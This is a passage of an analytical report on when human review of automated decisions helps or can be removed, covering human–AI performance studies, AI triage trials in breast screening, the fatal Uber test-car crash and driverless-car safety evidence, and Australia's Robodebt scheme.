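The studies so far mostly tested the effects of bad advice, so they may make human review in general look worse than it is. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

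People with AI did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both outcomes. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. A medical example in Sánchez's review resembles the hotel case. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it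 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Models have improved greatly since then, so AI is probably now better than people at more tasks.

The heart-sound experiment fits the pattern only in its first block, where the AI was better than the participants and they lowered its accuracy. In the later blocks people were better than the AI, so by the average pattern the combination should have outperformed both, but it did worse than people alone. Perhaps people overrule a weak AI well when they know it is weak, but these participants had just read that this one was 96% accurate. The results in the meta-analysis also varied widely, and experimental tasks may not resemble those in hospitals or government offices.

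More recent work suggests that people could do better if they had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. A typical experiment had one session with 30 cases and no feedback. When the AI explained its recommendations but participants received no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the experiments varied feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

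Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn poorly from noisy or delayed feedback. That may be why feedback did so little for the physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues, where some patients recovered without the drug and others took it and did not recover. Call screeners face a harder problem, because when they dismiss a report, no investigator finds out whether they were right.

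Another option is to collect the person's answer and the AI's separately and combine them by a fixed rule, so that neither can sway the other. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a test of this method on more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. The method saves no labour, since doctors still have to work through every case without help, and it depends on their keeping the skill to do so.

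## Breast screening: removing readers on trial evidence

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram separately. Researchers in Sweden and Spain have tested whether AI can take over part of that work. They counted the cancers that each approach found and missed, so their case for removing readers does not depend on how often one reader overruled another.

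### Double reading and the cancers it misses

In Germany, two radiologists read each scan independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). If either finds a scan suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. This *double reading* is meant to catch cancers that one reader would overlook. But it doubles the work, and about 97% of scans turn out to be normal, according to the software company Vara.

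Even with two readers, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Most of the others are *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening round has found nothing, either before the woman's next round or within two years of her final one.

An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier scans of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 of the scans (31%) and none in the other 82, even though they knew that a cancer had followed.

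### The Swedish trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme, tested whether most scans need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned women to standard double reading or reading with AI support. The final analysis covered 105,915 of them. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. The program also helped the radiologists look for suspicious findings.

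The trial removed the second reader in most cases, which cut the reading workload by 44%, according to the expert position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A radiologist still read every scan. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group.

Those extra cancers do not prove that the method is safe, because some may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, and the method could still have missed more of the dangerous ones. The trial's main outcome was therefore the interval cancer rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom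 screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

### What the trial had to rule out

When an ordinary statistical test finds no difference between two methods, the methods may be equally good, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. A *non-inferiority test* avoids this ambiguity. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest worsening they would accept. The new method passes only if the data rule out a worsening larger than that margin.

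MASAI's margin was 20%, so with 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women under double reading, the AI group's rate could be at most about 2.11. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the double-reading rate was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The top of that interval is below 1.20, so the AI-supported method met the margin. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers.

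The trial passed narrowly. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, and two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the top of the range above 1.20. A trial half as large with the same rates would have failed, because its range would have reached about 1.34. A smaller sample therefore makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass, but it makes a clean audit more likely.

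Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable, which cannot be settled by statistics. In a programme that screens a million women, a 20% rise in interval cancers would mean about 350 more. If only 31% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan, as in the Swiss study, radiologists would have to miss about 64% more visible cancers to cause such a rise. A 20% margin may therefore allow reading to worsen by more than 20%.

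### Leaving scans unread

The Spanish study AITIC went further than MASAI by testing a method in which nobody reads the scans that the AI rates as lowest risk. An earlier study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams* (2019), had measured the effect of different cut-offs on a ten-point scale. Leaving scans with scores of 1 or 2 unread cut the workload by 17%, but 1% of the scans with cancer were among those left unread. Raising the cut-off to 5 increased these figures to 47% and 7%.

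Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues set the cut-off at 7 in AITIC, which they published in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, they applied two methods to the scans of 31,301 women in Córdoba. Under the standard method, two radiologists read every scan without AI. Under the AI method, Transpara classified 19,917 scans as normal and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with its help, which reduced the number of readings by 63.6%.

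| | Standard double reading | AI method |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found only by this method | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |

Of the 24 cancers that only the standard method found, 11 were in scans that the AI method left unread, and 13 were in scans that two radiologists had read with the AI's help. The researchers could count those 11 only because radiologists were reading the same scans for the standard method. In a programme that left those scans unread, nobody would have found these cancers at screening. The count also excludes any cancer in an unread scan that the standard readers missed.

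The AI method found 30 more cancers but also recalled about 220 more women. AITIC's margin was 5% for both cancer detection and recall. Detection improved, but recall rose by almost 15% and failed the test. (The trade reporter Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrote that recall had passed, which does not fit a 5% margin.)

AITIC could not compare interval cancers between the two methods because each woman had the benefit of both. If she later developed cancer, researchers could not attribute that outcome to one method. According to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Elías-Cabot and colleagues consider automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance necessary before any programme leaves scans unread.

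### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report a screening scan as normal without a radiologist reading it. Vara called it the world's first such certificate for breast AI. At least one radiologist must still read every scan that the software does not classify as clearly normal. Eleven months earlier, Vara had obtained a certificate for its AI as an independent second reader.

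Vara named PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, as an important part of the evidence. PRAIM covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Radiologists read all the scans, including the 57% that the software tagged as normal, so the study did not test whether the software could clear scans without them, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* pointed out. The radiologists also chose for each scan whether to use the AI, and some used it mainly for scans tagged as normal. This biased the comparison so badly that the researchers had to change their planned analysis. After adjusting for the bias, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. Vara funded the study and employed some of its authors.

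The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal. Screening with AI would still have found about 17% more cancers than standard double reading, with 15% fewer recalls. The calculation subtracted only the 20 cancers that radiologists had found among the tagged scans in the AI group.

That number may be too low. Radiologists using the AI could see the tag, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged scan. They and their colleagues found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged scans in the AI group, compared with 0.23 where neither radiologist used the AI. The difference could be due to chance or to which scans radiologists chose to read with AI, but automation bias would produce the same pattern. At the higher rate, the AI group's tagged scans would have yielded about 36 cancers instead of 20. That is still far fewer than the 204 cancers that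 radiologists in the AI group found after an alert made them reconsider a scan they had passed. The calculation therefore somewhat supports leaving tagged scans unread, although it omits cancers that everyone missed.

Vara credits the certificate largely to ATMON, a system that monitors the AI at each site. It tracks changes in mammography equipment, the condition of the software, daily performance signals, and the rates of cancer detection and recall. If these move outside set limits, which Vara's announcements do not give, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. Factory inspection uses similar rules to restore fuller checks.

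They also don't name any programme that uses the new mode. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, wrote that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". National guidelines determine whether they can, and Germany, where Vara's software is already widespread, still requires two doctors to read each scan independently, according to DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte?* (2026).

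### Radiologists' objections

Radiologists' organisations had objected to this kind of AI years before Vara's certificate. In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America asked the FDA, the US medical device regulator, to hold off on autonomous AI, including programs that pick out normal scans. They argued that nobody had research-based criteria to ensure that such programs work equally well at different clinics, as Ridley reported in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. Their leaders also said that reading screening mammograms safely still required a radiologist's active involvement, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology leaders urge proceeding with caution with autonomous AI*. AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight* reports that the Australian and New Zealand college has since asked its members to supervise AI tools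 closely.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that most scans do not need a second radiologist, at least in Sweden, but it does not show that they can be read without any radiologist. On differences between clinics, Vara agrees that an AI's performance can shift with new equipment or a changing population, and proposes ATMON to address this. Vara also says that programmes short of radiologists cannot keep reading every scan twice.

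ATMON provides some of the monitoring that the American organisations wanted, but they wanted the doctors who interpret the scans to do it, possibly with registries run by trusted third parties. Vara built ATMON to monitor its own product. Outside doctors could check Vara's judgement more easily if the company published the limits and each site's results.

Muff compares the software to an autopilot that hands control back to experienced pilots. But pilots stay in the cockpit throughout the flight, while a clinic that needs fewer readers may let some of them go. It could suddenly need them again. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an unexpected IT fault kept 29% of women's scans from reaching the AI, and the AI's exclusion criteria ruled out another 10% of the examinations it could have read.

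### Why this is better evidence than agreement

If a low override rate were enough to justify removing the second reader, screening programmes could have done so long ago. In MASAI's interim analysis, which Sánchez summarises, the programme recalled about 2% of women, so a second reader who marked every scan normal without looking would have agreed with its final decision about 98% of the time.

MASAI instead measured interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings when a woman finds a lump or has other symptoms. Doctors diagnose these cancers whether or not anyone disagreed about the scan, so a tumour that both the AI and a radiologist overlooked can still be counted. Many interval cancers are unavoidable, so the AI group's rate of 1.55 per 1,000 has to be compared with the control group's to tell whether it is a good result. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the AI group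 contained healthier women.

Setting the margin beforehand kept the researchers from deciding after the fact that a disappointing result was close enough. The three studies differ considerably on these points:

| | MASAI | AITIC | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading removed | Second reader for most scans | Both readers for 64% of scans, but only in the comparison | None; a later calculation removed both for 57% |
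| Comparison | Women assigned at random | Both methods on the same scans | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| Interval cancers | Main outcome | Not measurable | Not yet reported in the 2025 paper |
| Margin | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The evidence is therefore strongest for the smallest change, removing one of two readers, and weaker for leaving scans unread.

It is also clear who is responsible for the decision to remove a reader. MASAI's researchers concluded that health services could consider the method, and left the choice to those services. In Germany, someone would have to change a binding guideline. The G-BA (2025), the committee that decides what the country's public health insurance covers, has pointed out that changes to how radiologists read scans directly affect the balance of benefit and harm. If a programme removed a reader this way, it would be clear who had approved the change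 and on what evidence, unlike in an office where managers lower a threshold two points at a time. Vara's certificate is less transparent, since the company has not said which body assessed it.

### Other women and newer software

A result from four Swedish sites may not hold elsewhere, partly because local rules differ. In Córdoba, either radiologist can recall a woman without the other's agreement, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, while German radiologists confer first, so the same AI could affect recalls differently. In an American study described by Imaging Technology News (2025), radiologists reading standard mammograms found 88.6% of cancers and recalled 7.2% of women. An AI system found 94.0% of cancers when every scan rated intermediate risk or higher counted as positive, but 41.8% of women had such scans. When only the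 highest-risk scans counted, it found 74.4%.

Subgroups are harder to assess because interval cancers are rare. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities, but it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. A group that made up a tenth of the women would have had about eight interval cancers with AI and nine without, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the rate. In AITIC, nine of the 11 cancers in unread scans were in women examined by tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although fewer than half of the women in the trial had this examination. This is a reason to test the tomosynthesis group separately.

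The software changes too. MASAI and AITIC both used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. For interval cancers, the outcome that MASAI was designed to measure, the shares were almost the same, 44.5% and 45.0%.

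Interval cancer results take years to collect. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and its interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. During PRAIM, which lasted about 20 months, Vara updated its AI models three times. At that pace, a programme would replace each version well before the two years needed to learn how many interval cancers followed its use. The wait would be longer in Britain, which screens women every three years.

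Faster signals cannot fully make up for the delay. A typical PRAIM site screened about 2,000 women a month, and at 6.7 cancers per 1,000 it would find about 13. Chance often moves such a count by three or four. If a fault caused one in five of these cancers to be missed, the count would fall to about 11, which is within normal monthly variation. ATMON could detect on the same day a new scanner or a jump in the share of scans marked normal, but it would need many months of results to detect a moderate rise in missed cancers at one site.

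Radiologists could also read a random sample of the scans that the AI had cleared. But AITIC's standard readers found only 11 cancers among 19,917 such scans, so a programme would have to read about 18,000 to find ten. It is much quicker to test each update on stored scans from women whose later health is known, as the Norwegian researchers did. This can show that a new version misses cancers the old one caught, but not how the new version will perform on images from next year's scanners. To measure that, a programme would still have to link its records to later diagnoses and keep a comparison group whose scans radiologists continue to read.

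## Safety operators in driverless cars

A safety operator sits in the driver's seat of a self-driving test car and takes over when the software makes a mistake. The operator is on the loop, because the car keeps driving whether or not anyone is watching. A safety operator may have only seconds to notice a failure, whereas breast screening programmes can take years to count the cancers they missed. Several companies now carry passengers with no safety operator on board, and defend this partly by citing the miles their cars have driven.

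### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

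| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Using lidar, the software switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
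| 1.2 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered them.

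Uber deliberately built in the one-second delay before braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

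The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The operator had a clear view and the street was lit, but her phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, so a hazard that appeared at a random moment would have had about a one-in-three chance of coming while she was looking away.

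Nineteen minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later. However, an alarm cannot help with a failure that the software does not recognise. Even an alert at the start of the one-second delay would have left her only 1.2 seconds to react.

### Complacency and supervision

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". People watch a system less closely when it rarely fails. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Watching a show at work was also a plain breach of the rules, but that is compatible with complacency, since she could hardly have followed a show in a car that needed correcting every minute.

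The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one operator with a simplified tablet, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators per car.

The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. The extra work probably did not cause this crash, because the tablet's data showed she was not using it at the time, though she told investigators she was. The loss of the second operator seems more important, because a second person might have seen Herzberg, and the operator would have found it harder to watch television beside a colleague.

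Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. It usually checked only after someone reported a possible breach, so the figure does not show how common phone use was. The operator in the crash had a clean record and had received a performance award for late 2017, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed her recordings. Even a few minutes of video, picked at random from a trip like the one that ended in the crash, would probably have revealed her phone use.

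Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber had practical reasons for each of these choices, but together they made preventing a crash depend almost entirely on the operator's attention.

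When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's automatic braking on and limited speed to 25 mph. A new camera system alerted the operator if she looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The camera system can detect inattention even on days when nothing goes wrong, which a count of her interventions cannot do.

### The 275 million miles

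To remove the operator, a company needs evidence about how the car drives without her. Miles driven with her on board are weak evidence, because she may have prevented crashes. How often she took over has the same weakness as the override rate. California requires companies to report these "disengagements" every year, and the NTSB cites a criticism that a company could lower its count by letting the software keep driving in riskier situations.

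Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the research organisation RAND, asked how many miles a fully autonomous fleet would need to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the failure rate *F* is 0.0000000109 per mile. The rule of three, applied to miles instead of files, gives the number of miles *n* that a fleet must drive without a death for 95% confidence that its rate is no higher:

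*n* ≈ 3 / *F* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

The calculation assumes that nobody dies, a condition that is hard to meet even for a good fleet. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A fleet twice as safe would cause 1.5 on average and would have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was better.

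They concluded that companies could not establish their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone. After release, miles accumulate much faster. Waymo, the Google sister company that runs the largest American driverless service, provides more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). If an average trip is five miles, the fleet covers 275 million miles in about two years, but the public shares the risk while the evidence is being gathered.

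The miles also have to come from the same system. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes an exchange in which the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that such calculations assume that neither the car nor how people use it changes. A software update or a move from city streets to freeways breaks that assumption.

### What smaller crashes can show

Less serious events are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. These are Kalra and Paddock's figures:

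| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show the fleet is no worse | Miles to show a fleet is 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A car that avoids minor collisions may still have a rare, deadly fault. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In 33 of them another vehicle hit a test car, in one a test car hit a bent post, and in another a test car hit a parked car. The other two were vandalism. Uber could not have learned from that list that the software was unable to predict the path of a woman crossing the road with a bicycle.

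The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes go unreported, which would make human drivers look safer than they are. Human driving also changes over time. The American traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

### Driverless services in late 2026

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo carries passengers without a safety operator in 15 American cities. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers reported substantially fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers in the same places. That distance is enough to draw some conclusions about injuries, but it is only about a fifth of the 275 million miles. The comparison also predates Waymo's public freeway rides, which began in November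 2025.

Tesla's evidence is much weaker. In July 2026 it said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" covers every crash that would enter the official figures, human drivers would also have about a 49% chance of driving that far without one. The result is compatible with a crash rate up to four times the human rate.

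In September, Tesla began passenger service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no fixed steering wheel or pedals. Cybercabs had eight crashes in the first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and that both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver. Without the number of miles driven, the count is weak evidence of how safe the cars are.

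In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) argues from federal crash reports that crashes of Tesla's robotaxis are rising faster than their mileage. Motorhead also counts five interventions by remote operators and questions whether the cars are as autonomous as Tesla says.

### What remote staff can do

Remote staff can help a car that has stopped or needs advice. Waymo says its staff answer requests from the car while the software keeps control of the driving. If the car waits for an answer, the person is in the loop for that manoeuvre. Some companies' staff can also drive a car remotely, which brings its own risks. One of Tesla's crash reports to the federal regulator describes a "remote operator collision", according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

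Remote staff are poorly placed to do what the operator in Tempe was supposed to do. An attentive person in the driver's seat had two to four seconds to react. Someone in an office would lose part of that time to network delay and understanding the scene, and might be responsible for several cars. California requires companies that test without an operator to monitor each vehicle's status remotely and continuously, but checking that a car is working normally is different from watching the road ahead of it. If the software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, that error would not trigger a request for help.

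### Permits and companies' own decisions

In Arizona, Uber could cut its crew from two to one without asking the state. It never filed an application or safety statement there, because its cars always had at least one operator. Under stricter guidance that Pennsylvania published four months after the crash, a company testing above 25 mph needs either a second person in the front or extra training for a single operator. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there in 2019 had applied, and all used two operators.

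California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and public use. By January 2019 it had approved 62 permits of the first type, one of the second and none of the third. The state's Public Utilities Commission also regulates passenger service. In August 2026 it allowed Waymo to expand in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

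The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates the vehicle at the federal level. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency approved paid rides in Amazon's Zoox, a car without a steering wheel, but capped the fleet at 2,500 vehicles over two years. Zoox still needed state and local approval. Tesla did its own certification that the Cybercab meets all the federal standards that apply to it. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) shows that the agency opened an audit of that decision on the day service began. Neither NHTSA's approval nor Tesla's self-certification establishes that the software drives well, and NHTSA's head said in July that the agency was still creating performance requirements.

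A regulator can also withdraw part of what a permit allows. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed the rides in late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed work zone near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, effective 11 November, until the company shows that they can handle such situations.

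Waymo says the Burlingame incident involved no collision or injury, so it would not have appeared in a crash rate. Half a million safe trips a week on other streets would not have revealed the fault either. The DMV acted on the specific failure, but it had set no public limit in advance for when human oversight would be restored, so its order depended on officials' judgement.

Companies can also take precautions without being ordered to. Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin too, where California has no authority (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Stricter permits may not make testing safer, and the NTSB noted in 2019 that no comprehensive study had compared the states' results. But a company can reverse a voluntary precaution without permission, whereas Waymo now has to convince the DMV before it returns to California's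 freeways.

The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can apparently still test on those freeways with a safety operator in the car.

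## Australia's Robodebt: when an average replaced the case officer

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits, according to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared benefit records with tax records. Officials used to investigate any mismatch before claiming money. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain it themselves, and if they did not, the software estimated their income by averaging. Lawyers, staff and tribunal members recognised early that this was an error, but the government kept using the method for years.

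### How officers had checked mismatches

Australian employers report each worker's pay for the year to the tax office. Benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so a mismatch between annual and fortnightly records does not prove an overpayment. Before 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department could claim a debt only after this process. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes the process in its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

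Before Robodebt, officers seldom used averages, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Under Robodebt, the average alone was enough. Recipients had to go online and account for pay from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, or only confirmed the yearly total, the software averaged their pay and calculated a debt.

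In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer had been in the loop, because the department claimed a debt only after an officer had worked on the case. Robodebt in effect put the recipient on the loop, because the department claimed a debt by default unless she intervened. She had no training for this, and might never have received the letter if she had moved house.

### Turning a year's pay into a debt

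Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, or A$2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly declares that she has no income. Spreading the A$26,000 evenly over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight without work. The table uses a simplified, invented income test in which a benefit of A$600 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

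| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights with work | 13 fortnights without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$450 |

She owes nothing, but the scheme calculates a debt of A$5,850 (13 × A$450) and could add a 10% penalty, for a total of A$6,435.

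If her employer had reported the dates she worked, the software would have spread her pay over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers only had to report the tax year, and exact dates would not have helped someone whose hours changed from week to week. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year cover different months.

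An officer could have exposed this mistake by asking for one payslip from the months without work. The error was plausible and recurred in every file of the same kind, and an officer who only checked the division would have approved the debt. From July 2015, Human Services ran a manual version of the scheme while it built the online one. Staff handled these cases but also relied on the tax figures when a recipient did not respond, and the use of averaging rose sharply. Having staff handle each case therefore gave little protection once the rules no longer required them to find out what the recipient had earned.

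### What the headline figures counted

In 2014, before the scheme began, Human Services tested the method's accuracy by comparing averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. Some of the differences may have been small, and some of the people assessed did owe money, but the result was a strong reason not to treat an average as proof of a debt.

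The department's public figures concealed this problem. The department announced that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% an error rate, which the department denied. Neither figure measured how many of the debts were wrong. If the woman in the example did not reply, she would count among the 80%. Like an override rate, the 20% leaves out everyone who had a good objection but never managed to make it.

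The scheme looked more productive when people did not reply to its letters, because even a letter sent to an old address could add to the total of debts raised. In the 2015 pilots, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had processed.

False debts added as much to forecast savings as real ones, so the forecasts were no better as a test of the scheme. Successive budgets counted on A$4.772 billion in savings. The Commission estimated that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run, defend and wind up, a net loss of A$565 million.

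### Warnings that officials stopped or softened

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, received advice from its own lawyers in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 ministers received a brief saying that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income.

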